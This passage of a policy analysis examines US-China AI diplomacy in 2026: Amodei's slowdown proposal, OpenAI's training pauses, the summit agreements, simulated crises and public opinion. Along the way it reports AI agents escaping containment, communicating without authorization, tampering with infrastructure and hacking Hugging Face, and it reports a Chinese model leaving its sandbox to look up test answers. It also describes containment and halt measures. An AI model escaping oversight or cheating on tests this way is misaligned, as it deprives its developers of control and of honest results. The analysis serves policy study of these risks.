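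The plan can look worse to China even when it makes China safer. Suppose the controls work so well that the United States finishes first 80% of the time even at the slower pace, while China keeps racing. On the same invented numbers, the chance that anybody loses control falls from 23% to 10%. China's score still drops slightly, from 0.378 to 0.368, because a safe American victory is now far more likely and is worth only 0.3 to China. If China valued such a victory at 0.8 instead, its score would rise from about 0.66 to 0.75. So a Chinese official can fully believe the warnings about runaway AI and still oppose the plan if he thinks American dominance would be bad enough.

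Chinese commentators made the objection more plainly. In People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), reprinted from the Global Times, the technology analyst Xiang Ligang calls it a contradiction to say that pacing needs China's cooperation while trying to widen the lead over China. States have often negotiated while competing, so it isn't strictly a contradiction. But Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who has no need to defend Beijing, told the Associated Press that the obvious question was, if Washington restricts China's access to computing power and also wants its help with safety, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei's outline doesn't really answer this. Under it, China would give up the chips now and might get a share in global coordination later.

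Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds a different tension, asking why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. This seems a stronger objection to Trump than to Amodei, who wants to slow down because he doesn't assume it. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

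The Global Times also judged the safety claim by the companies' actions, which is a reasonable test whoever applies it. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out that the essay appeared one day after news that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion on the stock market, at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Anthropic had also signed contracts for computing power worth many tens of billions of dollars. Citing the Wall Street Journal, the article noted that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work.

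Amodei may still have been sincere. By the earlier arithmetic, a worried competitor without a binding agreement would keep going and ask somebody to bind everyone. But a foreign government could judge only by what it saw, which was a company growing as fast as possible while asking for limits on its Chinese competitors. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," the industry analyst Ma Jihua told Qi.

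The controls probably made the reception in Beijing worse, but they can't explain all the disbelief, because many Americans also doubted Amodei's motives. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry designs for its own benefit. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya saw it as a plan to concentrate power in Anthropic. Suspicion in China also extended beyond state media. Zhang reports that the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu's post, which expressed distrust of Anthropic and OpenAI, appeared the day after the essay and went viral. Even if the request for slower progress had not mentioned China, it would still have come from the company that gained most from freezing positions in the race.

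The controls did not win over American hawks either. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump and treated Amodei's essay as if it asked only for an American slowdown. Pairing the slowdown with controls therefore made the proposal easy for Chinese officials to criticize and won Amodei little support in Washington.

Pairing negotiations with a threat of tighter restrictions might work better. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and suggests using such a threat to get a mutual one. The threat would work only if China could avoid the restrictions by agreeing, so Washington would have to be willing to hold them back. Amodei's controls, however, are meant to stay, since their purpose is to widen the lead.

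In September Washington was following neither half of Amodei's plan consistently. It had approved the sale of H200 chips to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends that decision by arguing that, if superintelligence is far off, American companies' share of the world market may matter more than a few months' lead. A government that took the September warnings seriously would have had to drop that defense.

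### Who did slow down?

OpenAI slowed down twice, both times briefly. On August 18, a few weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). In early September, it released GPT-6 Astra, which it called the most intelligent model in the world.

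The second pause was broader. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It then cut frontier training off from the live internet and set its strongest models to test the barriers continually. It also built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

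These useful changes counter the common objection that nobody would know what to do with a pause. The pause also shows that a leading laboratory can stop its most advanced work for twelve days during a race and survive. But OpenAI stopped because of a containment failure inside the company. Although Altman had endorsed pacing the frontier eight days earlier, nothing suggests that OpenAI would have stopped on September 20 if the model had stayed offline. OpenAI used the pause to fix the problem, then went back to work at a pace of its own choosing.

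Neither government is known to have ordered or requested either pause, though Washington's earlier move against two Anthropic models may have had some indirect influence. The American project hardly slowed, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were free to continue and would have been the first to gain if OpenAI fell behind. No Chinese developer is known to have paused.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* proposes that democratic governments decide the rules and that no single laboratory should determine the pace of AI. The September pause shows how modest a first rule could be. A government could require every frontier developer to stop training when a model gets out of its test environment, and to resume only after an outside inspector has approved the repairs. The rule would not affect a careful company until something went wrong, and would then delay its training by perhaps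 two weeks. By early December neither Washington nor Beijing had adopted such a rule, and under existing rules OpenAI could have kept its models running on September 20.

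## Have Washington and Beijing accepted limits that bind both?

By early December 2026, American and Chinese leaders had not publicly agreed to limit the training or capability of any AI model, despite several chances to propose such limits, including three meetings that year. They had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other about accidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in major military operations. A government that will not slow its own developers usually argues that the rival's developers would carry on, and mutual limits would remove that excuse. In the small model described earlier, two states that both slow down do better than two that race, even if neither would slow down alone.

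### A promise about nuclear weapons

The first understanding is the best documented. On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in their accounts of the meeting. But they signed no treaty, did not define "control" and set up no way to verify compliance.

The Lima understanding did not require the United States to change its policy. Since 2022, American policy had required a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision on nuclear weapons. The understanding covers only the decision itself, so a leader could comply while relying on AI to detect an attack and recommend a response, with a few minutes to judge whether the AI was right.

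Still, the promise reflects a fear of losing control in the strict sense, because it would be useful even if nobody misused AI. The two leaders could agree on it easily because neither country expected to gain anything from letting a machine launch its missiles. It also limits how a state uses AI, not how fast it builds it, so both could race to superintelligence without breaking it.

### From Beijing to Washington

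Officials from the two countries had also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but no second round followed before Biden left office. The subject came up again when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In its fact sheet on the visit, the White House announced "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Chinese officials have used constantly since. Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was more doubtful about the new channels for dialogue. The visit produced no known limit on AI development.

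The September summit in Washington produced more. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, agreed on a formal AI dialogue and an emergency line for AI accidents, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Bessent hoped the two sides could agree on the main risks, and he listed runaway agents first. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only within the trade talks, since the Geneva talks came earlier. Having trade officials run the dialogue ensures that senior people attend, but it also makes AI safety a bargaining item alongside tariffs and soybeans.

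The leaders then confirmed the plan, and each government published its own version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In the American text, the countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and agreed to set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text has an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

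The two versions otherwise match closely, which is a good sign for the channel. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the difference in names is mostly harmless. But the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, and the Chinese government was still writing "AI" the next day. If the two sides can differ over what they agreed to call the technology, they could easily differ over something harder, such as what counts as losing control of it.

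Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States had proposed, before the summit, alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. That test would cover an uncontrolled AI agent in a power grid but might not cover one that deceived its developers for weeks before they caught it, although the deception could be the better warning of what was coming.

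OpenAI's second pause, over a model that had reached the internet, began the same day Bessent met He Lifeng. It is unclear from the published texts whether such an event would call for a message to Beijing. Washington may not even learn of the next one, since no federal law requires a developer to report it.

### Did the dialogue meet in November?

There is no public evidence that the next round of talks took place. In September Bessent expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. On November 10 he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the coming summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the talks were still due, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due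 in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. On November 24, five days after the summit, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as set for November.

The silence is noticeable because the two governments publicized their other meetings. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had met by video on November 13. Officials may have discussed AI privately in Shenzhen, or may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, but by early December the governments had announced no definition of an incident and no working channel.

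A possible agenda did appear in China. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person close to the Chinese negotiators who said that the two countries planned to discuss specific issues in November. The account itself suggested that the two sides first work out which model behaviors count as serious loss of control. It also suggested that they agree on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if it failed to do so. Finally, it called for China to take a full part in discussions of AI and for other countries to have more of a voice.

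A duty to report accidents by a deadline, with consequences for failing to do so, is a sensible place to start and more demanding than anything Washington has described in public. It would be the first AI obligation on both powers with any force behind it. It would still belong on the second step of the scale of restraint, because a government could report an accident and let the laboratory resume work the same day.

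In the Caixin essay that described the round as still to come, Gilad Abiri (2026) wanted the talks to move on to what developers must do before releasing a system. Talks on those requirements could reach the third step, though only China already has an approval process to build on.

### What happened in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The published accounts of what they agreed on AI differ much more than those of September.

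Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, contains one sentence about AI. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The sentence records Xi's position rather than an agreement with Trump. The account does not mention guardrails or military AI.

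American officials and the press described agreements. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into what it meant. He habitually calls all AI "superintelligence", so it is hard to tell whether they talked about chatbots or machines that surpass people.

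The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that these should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the nuclear promise to conventional war, and it would matter a good deal if both sides meant it. But more than a week later neither government had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Each army is also free to decide which attacks are too minor to count as "major", and these might include a cyberattack or a swarm of drones that picks its own targets.

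Bessent's account may well be accurate, since Xi's remark about human control is consistent with it and Chinese summaries of summits leave out many things. But only Washington has published the promise he describes, so Beijing could easily ignore it.

| Occasion | American account | Chinese account | What exists in writing | Step | Any limit on training or capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Matching summaries | 1 | No |
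| Beijing, May 2026 | "Strategic stability"; better communication | The same phrase | Summaries of the visit | 1 at most | None known |
| Washington, September 2026 | SI Dialogue and incident channel | AI Dialogue and incident channel | Nearly matching texts | 1; 2 once the channel works | No |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: guardrails | "Minimum guardrails" | Xi's call for coordination | No agreed text known | 1 | No |
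| Shenzhen, November 2026: military AI | Humans involved in major operations | No mention in the summary | Bessent's remarks | 1 | No; it concerns use |

### How could Trump oppose AI rules and agree to guardrails?

On the day of the "minimum guardrails", Trump also told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Headlines such as Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) presented this as a contrast between a president who wanted no rules and a Chinese leader who wanted safety.

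Trump's two statements are less contradictory than they seem. Global regulation would come from a body in which many countries have a say, and it could bind American companies, whereas a guardrail agreed with Xi is an understanding between two leaders that either can drop. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had drawn the same distinction after the September summit. Stan reports that he supported dialogue with China but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

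But this reconciliation works only while the guardrails don't restrict developers. A guardrail that required American companies to stop training at some level of capability would constrain AI in the way Trump objected to, however many countries had agreed to it. In September Trump had said that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His tone most likely changed in November because none of the proposed guardrails threatened that lead.

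Xi's call for "communication and coordination" would not slow laboratories in either country. The two leaders differ over who should write the world's AI rules, and China would gain influence if a large international body wrote them. But in Shenzhen they took almost the same position on whether to limit their own developers.

### What would each side give up?

Washington has offered to warn China of serious incidents, compare testing methods and keep people involved in major military operations. A warning would embarrass an American company and might help Chinese hackers find targets. Sharing test methods would give up little, and the military promise may add no new constraint at present, since a 2012 Pentagon directive already required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

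The United States already limits China's AI capability through chip controls and accepts no such limit on itself. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened those controls and extended them to data centers abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

The reporting deadlines and penalties that 玉渊谭天 suggested would demand more of Beijing than Washington's offers would demand of Washington. Beijing would have to tell its main rival about failures in Chinese laboratories, possibly within days. But these are the ideas of a social media account, not a government proposal, and Beijing's official requests would demand less of it. A general promise of human control binds nobody until someone specifies which systems would break it. Beijing also calls for an end to export controls, which would be a concession by the United States.

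Neither government's proposals would require its own companies to delay a training run. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the US-China dialogue involves no commitment to slow development.

There is a case for starting this modestly. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two governments might pick something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to build trust before they tackle AI and chips. Analysts quoted by CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the September working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The first American-Soviet agreements to limit nuclear arms took two and a half years to negotiate, from 1969 to 1972. After two months, it is too early to conclude that the AI talks have failed, but neither side has added a limit to the agenda.

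### Why has neither side asked for more?

By the earlier test, a state that refuses mutual limits it could verify must have some motive other than fear of losing control. Neither Washington nor Beijing has refused such limits, because neither has received a formal offer. But a government risks little by proposing them, since if its rival says no, it can carry on as before and blame the rival for the danger. A badly frightened government would surely propose them, so not doing so is evidence of another motive, though weaker evidence than a refusal.

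Doubt about the danger is part of the explanation. Trump said that what the September warnings predicted would not happen. Bessent takes accidents more seriously, but he told CNBC that OpenAI's management, not a group of agents, was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. On this view, a runaway agent is a management failure that a warning system and some corporate liability can handle. Chinese officials largely believe that AI is governable, and the *Qiushi* article's alarm about human survival has not visibly changed what they ask of Washington. The two governments have set up roughly what they would if they thought the danger was real but small.

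Washington and Beijing also distrust each other. After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Jensen Huang had just resigned as head of Nvidia after a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. Either government could reasonably fear that the other would sign a limit and then break it, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons.

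If distrust were blocking an agreement, we would expect Washington and Beijing to argue about verification. American and Soviet diplomats argued for decades over how many inspections a nuclear test ban would need. There is no sign that either government has asked for inspectors in data centers, proposed a way to count chips, or rejected such a proposal from the other. A limit on AI training would be difficult to verify, and that may still wreck a negotiation, but it cannot be what has prevented an agreement so far, because the two governments have not got as far as discussing verification.

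The evidence is strongest for the wish to stay ahead, at least in Washington. Trump gave it as his reason for not wanting new guardrails. In one interview, Bessent both praised the military understanding and called the American lead the best defense against Chinese models. He saw no conflict between the two because, he said, keeping a human involved in major operations has "nothing to do with competition", which is probably also why the two governments could agree on it.

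China wants to close the gap. According to Bessent, it has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own. If it expects that effort to succeed, a freeze would suit it badly. Suppose, in the small model, that mutual limits would fix the chances of finishing first at 70% for the leader and 30% for the laggard. The laggard then scores about 0.48, and it does better by racing only if it thinks racing would give it more than a 53% chance of finishing first. The leader would prefer to race only if it put its own chance above 92%. So a laggard that is moderately optimistic about its chips may turn down a freeze even if it fears losing control, while a leader with the same fear has much less reason to.

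The numbers are invented, and the comparison depends on how each side values a safe victory by the other. Even so, it suggests that American reluctance is better evidence of how much officials fear the technology than Chinese reluctance is. It also suggests that Beijing would be more likely to accept limits that let China keep catching up at a supervised pace than a freeze, though those limits would be harder to sell in Washington.

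The incident channel could indirectly affect whether the two governments accept limits. The Chinese account linked to the state broadcaster argues that without reports there can be no record of cases from which to work out how the risks are developing. Two governments that regularly reported incidents to each other might come to fear their own laboratories more. As the earlier example showed, a modest rise in fear can sharply reduce the confidence a state needs in its rival before it will keep a bargain. A channel built to manage accidents might therefore help most by making limits acceptable, if the governments use it.

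### Britain's proposal

Other governments have tried to get both powers to sign something broader, with little success. In February 2026, at a conference in Spain, 35 countries endorsed a non-binding declaration on military AI, but the United States and China both declined.

On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office sets out plans for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will seek when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

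Independent checks would go further than anything Washington and Beijing have discussed, if a failed check could stop a model. But Burnham has not proposed a limit on training, despite warning about the kind of AI that such a limit would be meant to prevent. The G20 is also an awkward forum, since the United States has already asked it not to govern AI, according to Stan. China might like the forum better because it wants more countries involved, but neither power is known to have responded. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

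According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before the dedicated British AI bill that a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

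## What moves a government to restrain its own developers?

At the start of 2026 the Trump administration was removing rules for AI developers. By the end of September it had asked them for early access to their models, forced one company to temporarily withdraw two models, and published an accord on misalignment. China rewrote its safety framework in the same months. Accidents and demonstrations of AI hacking ability are the obvious explanation, but simulations in which officials rehearsed AI crises and polls showing that voters want stricter rules may also have contributed.

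### What happened in 2026, and what officials did next

| Date in 2026 | Event | Official step | What the step addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's Claude Mythos displays a new level of hacking ability | Washington drafts an order on frontier models | Hacking |
| May 21 | Trump postpones signing the order | A weaker version follows on June 2 | Hacking |
| June | Anthropic has two stronger models on the market | Export controls force it to withdraw them for a time | Hacking |
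| By July 22 | OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face | The White House says it is monitoring the matter | Neither, at first |
| August 6 | An American firm says that China's Kimi K3 left a test environment | No Chinese measure is known to cite it | Neither |
| September 14 | None in particular | China's framework 3.0 lists escapes from test environments | Loss of control, as guidance |
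| September 20–25 | Xi visits Washington | The two countries agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Both |
| September 29 | Company heads meet Trump | Six companies sign the accord | Both, voluntarily |

The June order followed a demonstration of what AI models could do, not an accident. Mondaq's legal analysis, *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, says the catalyst was models that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, and names Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. A House Republican summary of the order mentions the risk from such models only in general terms and cites no incident.

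The demonstration also made officials want the technology. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) describes federal agencies clamoring for the model eight days after Trump signed the order, while the White House, which had tried and failed to ban Anthropic's products, gave them no guidance. Their demand makes sense as a response to a hacking threat, because defenders need the same tools as attackers, but it would be strange if they thought the model might escape human control.

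The display of hacking ability prompted Trump's executive order, but fear of falling behind weakened it. A broader version was postponed on May 21, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, attributes the postponement to concern about American competitiveness.

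### Did the escape at OpenAI change anything?

The escape of OpenAI's agents was much closer to loss of control. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported the company's disclosure on July 22. A month later OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), alongside an investigation by the evaluation group METR. OpenAI said the agents had communicated with one another without authorization and tampered with its infrastructure. It listed misalignment in training and evaluation among the causes and examined how well its safeguards had covered internal tests.

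The immediate official response was slight. Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, reported on July 23 that the White House was monitoring what the article called a cybersecurity incident. A month earlier, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that were not known to have escaped containment. The government therefore acted more forcefully against the ability to hack than against an agent that had hacked someone on its own initiative.

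Washington had a partial excuse, because it had no rule for this situation. Export controls apply to products that foreigners might obtain, and OpenAI's agents were running inside the company's own test systems. But Washington could have asked Congress for a rule or asked OpenAI to stop the tests, and it is not known to have done either.

The testing framework that officials finished in August might have been another response, but they had been working on it since June, before the public knew about the escape. Officials may have added tests for escape or deception after July, but outsiders could not tell, because the White House had still not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

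If the escape produced any rule, it was most likely the September accord, whose promises about misalignment and unintended access match what went wrong at OpenAI. Thorbecke credits the Hugging Face incident with starting that autumn's "safety reckoning". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to agreeing when he put runaway agents first among the risks to discuss with China, but he later blamed the attack on OpenAI's management.

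The timing suggests that the escape influenced Washington indirectly. Two months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the accord. Speaker Mike Johnson proposed a meeting with the industry on September 13, the day after Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing down, and the meeting took place on September 29. Amodei gave the escape as one of his two reasons for slowing down. It may have affected Washington mainly by alarming people inside the industry, who then alarmed politicians. The accord might not have happened without the essay, which would have been less persuasive without the escape.

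The incident channel with China also dates from that month. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes it as little more than an open line between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined the call when the Pentagon tried a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon affair.

### Kimi K3 and the question of whose accident it was

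The Chinese case is less clear. On August 6 Frontier Security, an American startup, said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, during a test of its hacking ability. The sandbox came from the UK AI Security Institute, so headlines such as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026) gave the impression that the model had escaped from a British government facility.

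The testers had used the default settings of an open-source tool from the institute. According to 凤凰网's *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026), the model found that it could reach some outside websites and looked up the answers on public pages, without attacking anyone. The institute called Frontier Security's claims about the sandbox inaccurate and irresponsible, because users are supposed to configure the tool themselves. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) presents the episode as a dispute over whether the model's guardrails or the sandbox's configuration was at fault.

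Both could be at fault. Someone left access open, and the model used it to cheat on a test. This is less serious than breaking into another company, but it is the same kind of behavior, and the model did it without being asked.

The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had suffered breaches similar to Kimi K3's, and that OpenAI's did more damage. But Frontier Security's chief executive said that Kimi K3 lacked guardrails that other advanced models have, and an American official could easily take that as proof that Chinese developers are careless.

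An accident at home should do more for restraint than an accident abroad, so long as officials blame the technology and not one company's managers. In the small model described earlier, believing that a rival is reckless makes a state only slightly more willing to race. If the state instead raises the estimate of its own risk from 20% to 30%, the value of racing drops from 0.623 to 0.553, compared with 0.506 for slowing down. The state still races, but the advantage of racing is much smaller, and the state becomes much more willing to keep a bargain.

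No Chinese official is known to have cited Kimi K3 as a reason for any action. The third safety framework appeared five weeks later and includes escapes from test environments, but a document that long must have been started before August. Its description of models breaking into real systems also fits OpenAI better than Kimi K3.

### What players do in simulated crises

Few real AI incidents have occurred, and officials can prepare for worse ones only by imagining them. Several groups have asked people to act as governments in a simulated AI race or AI disaster.

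In Intelligence Rising, the longest-running game, players sit around a table with cards and dice and act for governments and AI companies that compete to develop more powerful AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Most players came from groups already interested in AI.

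Players seldom agreed to slow down, and they often broke the agreements they made. Teams in second place often attacked the leader. This is roughly what the theory predicts for players who expect to be cheated. It gives some support to the idea that a laggard will resort to sabotage, but not to the idea that the prospect of sabotage makes a leader stop.

It is impossible to say exactly how often any of this happened, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues rely largely on facilitators' memories, and written forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games. Facilitators are more likely to remember a dramatic betrayal than uneventful, successful diplomacy.

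RAND's exercises come closer to actual government. Each lasts two hours and puts ten to sixteen people in the roles of the president's most senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and seven of them had been senior decision-makers. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

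In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and have spread around the world.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks. They thought they could not do both. Fear of losing control made these players want to cooperate with China, but only once someone had established that a rogue AI was responsible.

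It did less to make them restrain American developers. The players' three priorities were the ability to analyze AI models quickly, tougher infrastructure, and a response plan written in advance. They also wanted ways to switch off infected machines. These measures would help in a disaster, but none requires a laboratory to train its next model more slowly. The scenario starts after the agents have escaped, so the players concentrated on the emergency.

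In the companion report *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) tested a situation closer to a race. In six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario, players first heard that China was starting a $200 billion program to reach artificial general intelligence within twelve months, then that an American company claimed to have achieved it and wanted the government's support.

Players often recommended investing capital in American AI companies and relaxing energy rules, and they also considered giving the companies access to secret government data. Those who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

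This is the most direct evidence from any of the games on how the two fears work. Players who feared the technology more were readier to restrain their own side, which fits the theory, but they wanted to do it through a deal rather than by stopping alone. The report does not give the number of players who took each view.

By October 2025 RAND had run 52 exercises on nine such scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 hours across all participants, according to Girven. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of exercises. Canada's government has tried the method too. In spring 2025 the office that serves the Canadian cabinet ran a full-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's report on the exercise, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to act immediately on the most difficult scenarios, though it calls its findings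 preliminary.

### What the games cannot show

If players of Intelligence Rising race to disaster, we learn something about the players but not whether real AI is as dangerous as the game's, because the designers decide how dangerous that AI is, how quickly it improves and what happens when a team skimps on safety. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) therefore goes too far when it says the game "validates" the alarm about reckless competition.

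We may not learn much about real leaders from these exercises either. Players can propose an agreement with China without getting it through the Senate, or shut down the power grid without having to answer to hospital patients. No company lobbies them. RAND's exercises also had no Chinese team, so cooperating with Beijing only meant deciding to ask for it. And in Robot Insurgency, players learn for certain within a week whether the machines or their managers were to blame, which people argued about for months after the Hugging Face intrusion.

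RAND designed the exercises to find out what officials would want to know and have ready. It says it will need to run each scenario many more times before it can judge which policies work best.

None of these exercises is known to have changed a rule for developers. The nearest thing to an exception is a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, Joe Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in 2023 that the president had grown more worried about AI after watching it at Camp David. Biden soon signed the order that made developers report on self-replication and loss of oversight. Reed also mentioned fake images and cloned voices, and officials were already drafting the order, so the film was at most a small part of the reason for it. Still, Reed's account suggests that an imagined disaster can make an impression on the person who has to sign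 such an order.

### What does the public want?

Most Americans favor caution in AI development. In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The think tank was founded by Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. It wants the United States to win the competition with China, so it had no obvious reason to look for this result.

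However, the question mixes two concerns, so someone worried about stolen bank details would choose the first option without having any opinion about runaway AI. A survey by the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025 was more specific. Of 2,000 American adults, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. About 5% favored fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

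Many Americans evidently want both rules for AI and a lead over other countries. In the Gallup survey, about four in five also said it was important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. In a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors stricter regulation, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

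The careful option was described as a way to keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents could have chosen it because they feared foreigners. This makes the result weaker evidence of support for restraint in the face of a rival than it seems. A proper test would put the same question to two random halves of a sample and mention China to only one. Neither survey did this, so they cannot show how much the rivalry reduces support for restraint. They do show that a majority can favor caution even when the question mentions the race, which is more than most politicians seem to assume.

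All three surveys were taken before the events of 2026 and can't show what the Hugging Face intrusion did to opinion.

The evidence for China is much thinner. In a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 87% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. But people can trust AI without wanting it to advance faster, and those who answer online surveys in China tend to be richer and more urban than the rest of the country. Some may also hesitate to criticize a technology that the Party is promoting. These results therefore don't establish that the Chinese public opposes a slowdown. At most, Beijing is probably under less pressure to impose one.

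### Have voters changed any rules?

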